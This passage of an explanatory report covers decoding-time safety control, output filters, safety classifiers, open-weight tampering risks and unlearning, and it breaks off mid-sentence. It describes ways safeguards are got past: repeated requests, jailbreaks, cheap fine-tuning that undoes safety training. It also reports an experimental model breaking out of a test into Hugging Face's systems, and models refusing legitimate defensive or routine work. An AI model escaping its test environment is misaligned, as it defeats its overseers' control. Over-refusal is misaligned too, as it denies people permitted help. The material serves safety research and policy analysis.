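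In the earlier example, the prompt "You are such a" has base probabilities of 0.5 for "moron", 0.3 for "darling" and 0.2 for "star". Suppose their values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 2$, the probabilities become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. With $\lambda = 10$, the probability of "moron" falls to 0.0003, but it never reaches zero. Because values lie between 0 and 1, the formula can't reduce any token's probability by a factor of more than $e^\lambda$, which is about 7.4 for $\lambda = 2$ and about 22,000 for $\lambda = 10$.

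The guarantee is therefore that no other distribution at the same distance from the base model has a higher expected value. The expected value achieved still depends on the base model and on $\lambda$. If nearly everything the base model is likely to write is harmful, the best compromise may be mostly harmful too.

Mudgal and colleagues also describe a blockwise version, which samples K continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. The older best-of-K method writes K complete responses before it picks one, so the user has to wait for all of them. Choosing more often also seems to work better. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts, measuring each response by its lowest reward across several goals. Choosing among 4 candidates every 16 tokens gave a higher reward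 than choosing among 16 complete responses of 256 tokens.

### What a small error rate adds up to

The simplest way to lower the rate of harmful output is to let the model write its response, score it, and block it if the score is bad. Suppose that 2% of a model's raw responses are harmful, and that the filter misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good filter. Out of 100,000 responses:

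| | Written | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 98,000 | 980 | 97,020 |

About 0.10% of delivered responses are harmful, a twentieth of the original rate, and about a third of the responses the filter blocks are harmless. Over 1,000 independent requests that get an answer, the chance of at least one harmful response is still about 64%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the filter would have to miss only about one harmful response in 2,000, instead of one in 20.

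The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that requests resemble those the host used to measure the error rates. Someone looking for failures sends different requests, and the miss rate on those could be much higher than 5%. A host can therefore promise a low miss rate across its ordinary traffic, but not for every user.

### "Almost surely safe"

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a rate of zero unsafe responses. In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability 1". They prove a theorem about an ideal decoding program and then build a practical one, InferenceGuard.

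One approach models writing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making one choice after another. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The task cost measures how unhelpful the finished response is. The safety cost applies at every step, so the program can notice a problem before the response is complete. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing tokens, that has the lowest task cost while keeping safety costs within a budget $d$.

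The usual version of this problem, a constrained Markov decision process, only limits the average safety cost. Many cheap responses can then make up for a few terrible ones. Ji and colleagues want every response to stay within the budget, so they add a number to the state that keeps track of what is left:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_{\text{safety}}(y_t)}{\gamma}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.999 in the experiments, makes later costs count slightly less. Without discounting, a response with a budget of 10 and safety costs of 3, 4 and 5 has 7 left, then 3, then −2. This remaining budget, $z$, is the safety state. Finally, the method makes the task cost infinite as soon as $z$ is zero or less.

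The theorem guarantees that the best policy for this altered problem stays within the budget with probability 1, provided its expected cost is finite. An over-budget response has infinite cost, so if the policy gave one any positive probability, however small, its expected cost would be infinite too.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Safety costs are never negative, so the program can't win back budget it has spent.
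- For the given prompt, some policy stays within the budget. Otherwise every policy has an infinite cost and the theorem doesn't apply.
- The program finds the best policy.
- The model's activations and logits contain everything needed to work out the costs and the next state. The costs and transitions must also satisfy some technical continuity conditions.

InferenceGuard only approximates this ideal, because it replaces infinity with a large number $n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, an over-budget response with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.001 to the expected cost, so the best policy may still allow it. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal costs converge to those of the infinite version as $n$ grows, but no particular $n$ provides the guarantee. InferenceGuard also searches for a good response instead of computing the best policy. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps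 the best quarter and repeats. If every candidate looks unsafe, it tries once more while avoiding the tokens that failed, then continues with the candidates it has. A small extra network, the critic, can help by predicting from the model's activations whether a response will end within the budget.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The table shows the share of responses within a budget of 10 and the seconds per response. The "best of 200" method generates 200 responses and selects one using the same budget rule.

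| Method | Alpaca, within budget | Alpaca, seconds | Beaver, within budget | Beaver, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 1.1 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Best of 200 | 60.1% | 58 | 97.8% | 58 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

On Alpaca, 9% of the responses still went over the budget. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its "almost surely" guarantee applies to the ideal policy, which the search didn't find. The result is still a large improvement, but the method takes about 65 times the base model's running time.

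The 100% for Beaver comes from a test set of 3,400 prompts. Even if none of them led to a failure, the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.09% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would give about a 59% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests. A bigger problem is that the cost model that guided the search also graded the results, so the 100% shows only that every response passed that model's scoring, and some could still have been harmful. That model's average costs were below zero for Beaver, so its raw scores don't meet the theorem's first assumption either. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

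### A limit on needless interventions

Steering also changes responses that would have been fine. The value-filtered decoding of Einbinder and colleagues limits how often this happens. The program gives zero probability to any token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the other tokens in their original proportions:

$$\pi_c(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(y) \ge c\}}{\sum_u \pi(u)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(u) \ge c\}}$$

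The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With $c = 0.5$, the example above gives "moron" a probability of 0, "darling" 0.6 and "star" 0.4. Of all distributions that exclude the low-value tokens, this one is closest to the base model in KL divergence.

Einbinder and colleagues show that if the values are exact and at least one token always passes, filtering never makes a response less likely to be safe, and every response is safe with probability at least $c$. Setting $c = 0.5$ helps on a prompt that the base model nearly always answers harmfully, but it still allows a harmful response up to half the time.

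Their bound on needless interventions is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time and $c = 0.2$. Of 1,000 responses, 100 end up harmful. By the definition of value, responses whose value falls below 0.2 at some point go on to be harmful more than 80% of the time. There are only 100 harmful responses, so at most 125 can ever fall below the threshold, and at most 25 of those are safe. The filter therefore disturbs at most 25 of the 900 safe responses, or 2.8%. If $p$ is the probability of a safe response, the general bound is

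$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

averaged over the prompts. Raising $c$ to 0.5 raises the bound in the example to 11%.

In practice nobody knows the exact values, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate them from the model's activations. Because these are only estimates, the argument above no longer holds. They therefore run the estimator on a separate set of safe responses and choose the threshold so that the filter disturbs no more than a chosen share $\alpha$ of them. With this procedure, called conformal risk control, the limit holds for new prompts even if the estimator is poor, provided the prompts come from the same distribution as the separate set. But the procedure limits only needless interventions, so a filter with a poor estimator would stay within that limit and still let harmful text through.

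A token that should have zero probability can still be chosen. The program draws a batch of candidate tokens and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value so that generation can continue.

In one comparison on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. Controlled Decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%, but at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest setting in the paper's other tests. The filter's results came at $\alpha$ values of 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65, which allowed it to disturb roughly half or more of the responses that were already harmless. Across the full range of settings, the filter's main advantage was that its output stayed closer to the base model's at the same level of safety. Its responses were about as helpful as those of the other methods. Here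 too, a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the training data and graded the results.

### Detoxification without any training

The methods so far mostly need a trained helper of some kind. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, need only a toxicity score and the ability to run the model on altered input. Their method, TIDE, changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. It works by trial and error:

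1. The program generates a continuation and scores its toxicity. If the score is below 0.5, it stops.
2. It adds random noise to the embeddings several times, generates a continuation each time, and scores them all.
3. It averages the random changes, weighted by how much each one raised or lowered the toxicity. This gives an estimate of the direction in which toxicity rises.
4. It moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction and starts again, up to 10 times.

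If $X$ stands for the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ for the random changes and $\mu$ for their size, the estimated direction is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words. A separate limit keeps the embeddings close to the originals.

GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in three tries for 63.9% of 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. TIDE reduced this to 0.3%, GeDi to 25.0% and DExperts to 56.2%. TIDE raised perplexity from 4.13 to 5.53 and took up to 9 seconds per prompt. These tests used a temperature of 0.1, so the numbers aren't comparable with the earlier DExperts results.

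TIDE's near-zero toxicity rate follows almost directly from its procedure, because the program keeps going until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the test then counts how often Perspective gives a score above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this advantage and also graded the output with Detoxify, a different classifier. TIDE still had lower toxicity than the alternatives at similar perplexity, which is better evidence that the text itself improved. The method comes with no bound on the rate of harmful output.

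### When the scorer is wrong

Searching hard for a good score can produce nonsense, as it can in PPLM without its safeguards. In the InferenceGuard experiments, a rival method that picked tokens using only the cost model kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within the budget. But the average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the method's published examples are strings of barely connected words.

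*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that automatic toxicity scores diverged from human judgements. Detoxified models already scored so low that lowering their scores further would be weak evidence of real improvement. The paper also found that the language model picked up the classifier's biases. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that detoxification made models worse at continuing text in African-American English. The models also avoided that dialect and mentions of minority groups, because detoxification methods often treat both as signs of toxicity. This happened with both fine-tuning and decoding-time methods, so the fault lies more with the scorer and the data behind it than with either approach.

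An average can hide this kind of harm. The hypothetical filter above wrongly blocks 1% of harmless responses. If 5% of those responses are in a dialect the scorer handles badly, the filter could block 10% of them and only about 0.5% of the others, and the average would still be 1%. The $\alpha$ in value-filtered decoding can hide the same kind of harm.

Newer work measures a different side effect, the refusal of legitimate requests. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) steered Llama2-13b-chat with a much smaller model trained for safety. Weak steering had too little effect on safety, and strong steering made the large model much worse at school mathematics problems. Their method therefore adjusts the steering according to how often the small model's suggested tokens survive in the combined distribution. When the two models mostly agree, it favours tokens that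 both rank highly and falls back on the large model where they differ. When they disagree, it also allows the small model's own choices, which for a harmful request are usually the start of a refusal.

For biology, the evidence on needless refusals is mixed. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, used a set of harmless and high-risk prompts. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. The software company LatchBio gave models longer tasks to carry out as agents. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 16 combinations of model and agent software missed many concealed threats and also refused a significant share of routine work. The purpose of a long technical task may be harder to judge than that of a single question. LatchBio also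 tested openly available safety classifiers. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that, for every one, catching more threats meant accepting less routine work.

### How much of the work do classifiers do?

Large hosts combine several safeguards. OpenAI, for example, says it uses refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and later detection of misuse. The classifiers run on the host's servers alongside the model and can block a request or a response. They don't adjust token probabilities, so they aren't decoding-time control in the strict sense, but they are also outside the weights.

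From the outside, a user usually can't tell which safeguard produced a refusal. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates them. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. One test asked the model to help evade the screening of DNA orders, something it should always refuse:

| Variant | Requests refused |
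|---|---|
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Early variant, biological classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, biological classifiers off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

In the early variant, the refusals trained into the model had almost no effect on this test, and nearly all the refusals came from the classifiers. The production system refused every request throughout, so its users would not have noticed the problem. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request even without classifiers. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, 2026, and received updated variants on November 6, before the public release on November 17.

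The result covers one benchmark, so it doesn't show how much classifiers contribute to refusals in general. Their contribution also differs between companies. LatchBio attributed the refusals in its tests of xAI's Grok 4.6 mainly to the model itself, unlike those of the other models it had assessed. On BioTIER, however, the best results again came from combining trained refusals with system-level safeguards. The top models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts this way, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

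None of these safeguards removes the underlying ability. With its classifiers off, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Britain's AI Security Institute also switches safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. SecureBio points out that classifiers can fail and that a host may turn them off for trusted customers, so it wants the model itself to refuse as well.

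## Why did open weights turn attention to removal?

People who download published weights can run the model without the host's classifiers, steering models or decoding program, so any safeguard against them must be in the weights. This is the main technical reason developers of open-weight models became interested in unlearning and data filtering. Open weights only partly explain the shift, because researchers also had other reasons to remove knowledge from models, some of which predate open-weight models.

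### Safeguards that stay behind

If a developer publishes a base model with an expert and an anti-expert for DExperts, a user who loads only the base model gets the same output as if the control strength were zero. Even users with no interest in insults have a reason to leave out the steering models, which take up memory and slow the program down.

Filters are just as easy to leave out, because the user can delete the line of code that calls the filter. The developer could write a program that won't run without the filter, but the user could edit that program on their own machine or load the weights in a different one.

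| Safeguard | Where it is | What a downloader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Steering models | Separate weights and decoding code | Steering, if they choose to run it |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models | Filtering, if they choose to run it |
| Monitoring and account bans | The host's servers | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Refusals, until someone trains them away |
| Unlearning and data filtering | The weights | A model with less of the knowledge, until someone teaches it again |

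Casper and colleagues therefore leave output filters off their list of safeguards for open-weight models, which includes only safeguards that apply to open releases and aren't trivial to disable. They also note that filters aren't specific to open models, since hosts use them too. The list has five entries: curating the training data, tamper-resistant training and unlearning, testing how a model behaves after tampering, releasing a model in stages, and tracing copies after release. Only the first two change what the weights contain.

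The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, makes the same point about content filters, blocklists and "prompt shields". People sometimes get around these safeguards on hosted models too, but with direct access to the weights they can remove them entirely.

Labels for AI-generated text have the same weakness. A host can add a watermark while the model writes, but Tse and colleagues note that someone who runs the model locally can generate text without one. Licences are not part of the weights either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

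### No recall and no monitoring

A company that hosts a model can repair a weak safeguard, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. If OpenAI had already published that variant's weights, it could have published improved ones, but people could have kept using the originals. Tse and colleagues note that a fix for any flaw in an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it.

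The loss of monitoring has a less obvious effect, which is to weaken the safeguards in the weights too. Suppose a model's trained refusals fail on one attempt in 100, independently each time. If a host closes an account after 20 attempts, the user has about an 18% chance of getting an answer. Running the model at home, the same user can try 1,000 times, and the chance rises above 99.99%. The refusals are equally reliable in both cases, but only the host limits the number of attempts.

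Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to figure out how a compiled program works. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

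Tampering has already done harm outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm from modified text models is harder to measure, partly because no one can see how people use their copies.

### Was the release of weights really the cause?

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, and PPLM needed them to work. So the detoxification researchers of 2019 to 2021 were building removable safeguards for a model that anyone could already run without those safeguards. Public weights alone were therefore not enough to make people give up on steering.

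Steering made sense when the aim was to protect users from insults they hadn't asked for. Gehman and colleagues were worried about models that respond to harmless prompts with insults. A company that runs a chatbot or an autocomplete tool wants to avoid that as much as its customers do, so it will leave the steering on. Someone who does want insults has little reason to turn it off, because they can write insults without GPT-2.

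Hazardous knowledge is different because a user who asks a model how to reconstruct a virus wants the answer and may be unable to find it elsewhere. If that user has the weights, they can choose not to run the safeguard meant to stop them. The change in which harms people feared therefore seems at least as important as the change in how developers released their models.

The two changes overlapped in time. Large downloadable models such as BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, appeared in 2022. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts a timeline of the key releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, followed by Llama 2 in July, Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion weights, about 270 times as many as the largest GPT-2. These models could answer technical questions that GPT-2 could not.

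WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, appeared in March 2024 together with an unlearning method. Li and colleagues assumed an adversary who reaches the model through a developer's interface, not one who has the weights. Removal helps in that setting too, because a jailbreak may get past the filter and the trained refusals, but it can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has.

Later in 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which sought safeguards that would survive further training by a hostile user. The paper is the clearest example of how open weights shifted the question from whether a developer can remove knowledge to how long the removal lasts.

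Unlearning would exist even if no weights were public, because privacy and copyright gave researchers separate reasons to develop it. Those reasons apply to hosted models as much as to open ones. Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, and privacy was one of their motives. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A host that blocks a person's name in the output still holds whatever the weights contain about that person, so an output filter is a poor way to meet a request for erasure. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama 2 to lose its knowledge of the Harry Potter books, and gave copyright as a reason.

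Fine-tuning services are another cause, one that has little to do with publishing weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had never released that model's weights, and the researchers paid to use its fine-tuning service. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite also used fine-tuning services.

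People who work on these safeguards give different reasons for doing so. Casper and colleagues, AISI, and Tse and colleagues all cite tampering, irreversible spread and the lack of monitoring. Li and colleagues had a hosted model in mind, and early unlearning research was about data that people wanted withdrawn. Open weights probably explain most of the interest in tamper resistance but only some of the interest in removal. Research on steering also continued. InferenceGuard, value-filtered decoding and TIDE all date from 2025 or 2026, and hosts still have reason to use such methods.

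### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the hosted ones, so it matters more that their safeguards can be removed than it would if the gap were years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

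Hacking is the ability that currently worries governments most, and the gap there looks somewhat wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI ran its own tests. Some were tasks that each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Others required a model to carry out a whole attack on a "cyber range", a simulated company network. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI added three new ranges for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

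| Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
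| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The five months in the last row run from June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, to November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. None of the figures include unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing model is larger.

It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and thinks it has broadly held since. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But even if the gap stays constant, open-weight models keep becoming more capable. AISI had rarely seen hacking ability rise as sharply as it did in April 2026 with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By November,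 anyone could download a model at the level of Mythos 5.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. While a dangerous ability exists only in hosted models, the hosts' classifiers can restrict it and defenders can use it first. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The gap also roughly limits how long a host's filters are useful, because blocking a request achieves less once the user can send it to an equally capable model at home.

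### What developers do before they publish

Since a developer can't take a model back, the obvious precaution is to tamper with it first. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning. The team tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in two fields:

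- Biology: it collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. The model could search the web while it practised.
- Cybersecurity: it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

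The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was possible in biology but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a much better test than asking the released version dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because it assumes that every safeguard fails and measures what the model can do then. The result still depends on OpenAI's team having tried as hard as real attackers would, and those attackers will have years to work on copies of gpt-oss with improving training methods.

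Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, took a similar approach to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a study that fine-tuned the models to bring out the worst they could do, and early access for four outside organisations. FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking, Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage, Scale AI at general misuse, and Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

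Both companies compared their models partly with what people could already download. This is reasonable for one release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. Over many releases, though, the accepted level of risk can rise. Each new model may add only a little to the one before, and a single careless developer can raise the baseline for everyone else by publishing something much more dangerous. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly addresses this by relating gpt-oss to a fixed level of risk. Thinking Machines Lab also accepts that matching existing models isn't enough by itself, and says it considered whether features such as image input and easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

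Neither of these procedures removes anything from a model. Moonshot tried removal with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks. But it cancelled about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor, which was 48 points and would have been 57.5 without the filtering. AISI found that the released model matches Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which also suggests that most of the ability is still there.

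Hacking may be an especially hard case for data filtering. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, and they give offensive and defensive security as their example. Moonshot advertises Kimi K3.1 Pro as a rival to the best American models at coding, and a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in programs already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

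The model's size itself offers some protection. Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-weight class. At one byte per weight, the file would take up about 3 terabytes, far too much for a home computer to run, let alone train further. But size won't stop a criminal group or a government that can rent the hardware.

Other developers have done less. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, can build working attacks on software without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The comparison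 also partly reflects how the models are released, since Anthropic can run classifiers around Claude but Z.ai can't run any on a stranger's computer. But their finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards hardly slow an attacker fits what AISI found with other open-weight models.

In November 2026, Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI published a risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends that developers set lower danger thresholds for open releases than for hosted ones. A company that hosts a model with a dangerous ability can reduce some of the risk by controlling access. Those controls are largely gone when the weights are public, so the evaluation before release has to trigger a response at a lower level of ability.

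### Should developers publish weights at all?

Others conclude from the weakness of external safeguards that the most capable models should stay closed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a public dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run both open and closed models.

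Gomes thinks restricting the release of weights misses the real weakness. Fine-tuning also strips safeguards from hosted models, so keeping weights private blocks only one way of removing the safeguards. He thinks European guidelines make this worse, because they impose new obligations on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet that threshold. He also expects restrictions to push users towards unmonitored services and foreign providers, and to hurt countries that can't train large models themselves.

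He is right that hosted models aren't immune, but they are easier to guard, because a host can supervise its customers' fine-tuning, while nobody supervises the owner of a downloaded copy. Gomes proposes controls in the chips that run the models, which would record or limit certain uses. These controls are also outside the weights, so they would apply only to people who use those chips, and he acknowledges that older hardware is a problem.

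Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises a more practical objection in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He says that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users, because others will publish them. According to the same article, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could still be effective, because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large American cloud, and the ban could cover both. It would not cover foreign servers, so the article also calls for cooperation with China. Such a ban could keep ordinary companies from using a dangerous model, but it couldn't delete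 the copies people already have.

Open weights also help safety research. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its answers, need to see its weights and activations, which are rarely available for a hosted model. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Work on removal benefits too, because outsiders need the weights to test whether a safeguard built into them can be undone.

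*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* takes this argument furthest. The main risk it considers is that far more powerful systems might escape human control and kill most people. Open-weight models could reduce that risk by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI, and this benefit could outweigh the deaths from their misuse. Whether it does depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much the research helps, and people disagree widely about both. Someone who considers an engineered pandemic the most likely catastrophe will reach a different conclusion.

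Defenders have practical reasons to want open models. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but safety restrictions meant to stop attackers made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

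So far there is little public evidence of serious attacks with open-weight language models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Lambert's argument on October 6 that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. In tests, the model had built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, so a lack of ability does not explain the lack of known attacks. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise, though that claim is about AI in general rather than open-weight models specifically. An attacker who uses a downloaded model leaves no record with the model's developer, so a lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence in either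 direction.

Governments have mostly chosen to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. EA Crux Project's *Open Source Safety* quotes NTIA's July 2024 recommendation that the US government improve its ability to monitor the risks but "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines Lab describes how this might work. The developer starts with monitored access, then offers fine-tuning on its own servers, and publishes the weights only if the evidence from each stage supports it. Decoding-time control and filters still work during the early stages.

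### Who still benefits from a filter that users can remove?

A company that downloads an open-weight model and offers it to its own customers becomes a host. Its customers can't switch off the company's filter or steered decoder, so these provide the same guarantees as on any other hosted model. Such a company usually wants a filter, and using one that comes with the model is much easier than building one.

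Filters also have an advantage over safeguards in the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's trained refusals, but it doesn't change the filter, which will still catch some of the harmful responses that the model no longer refuses to give.

How useful a filter is when users can switch it off depends on the harm. The filter in the earlier example reduced the share of harmful responses from 2% to 0.10%. If users who generate 90% of all responses keep it on, the overall share is 0.29%, a reduction of about 85%. If the harm is unprompted insults, that is nearly as good as a filter no one can remove. But if the harm is instructions for making a virus, the people who want them are likely to be among those who switched the filter off, and it does nothing to stop them.

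## How is harmful knowledge removed from the weights?

To unlearn harmful material, a developer fine-tunes the trained model on the forget set together with a retain set, a collection of text that stands in for everything the model should keep. Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss rises as it gets worse on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

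The methods differ mainly in their forget loss. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO) lower the probability of particular texts, while representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's activations.

Qiu and colleagues also describe an exact approach, SISA. The developer splits the training data into parts and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. To remove a document, the developer goes back to a copy that never saw it and continues training from there without it. This guarantees that the document no longer influences the model, but it has to be planned before training, so SISA can't be used on a model that was already trained without it.

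### Gradient difference: training in reverse

Ordinary training raises the probability of the texts in the training data. Gradient ascent does the opposite with the forget set, by minimising

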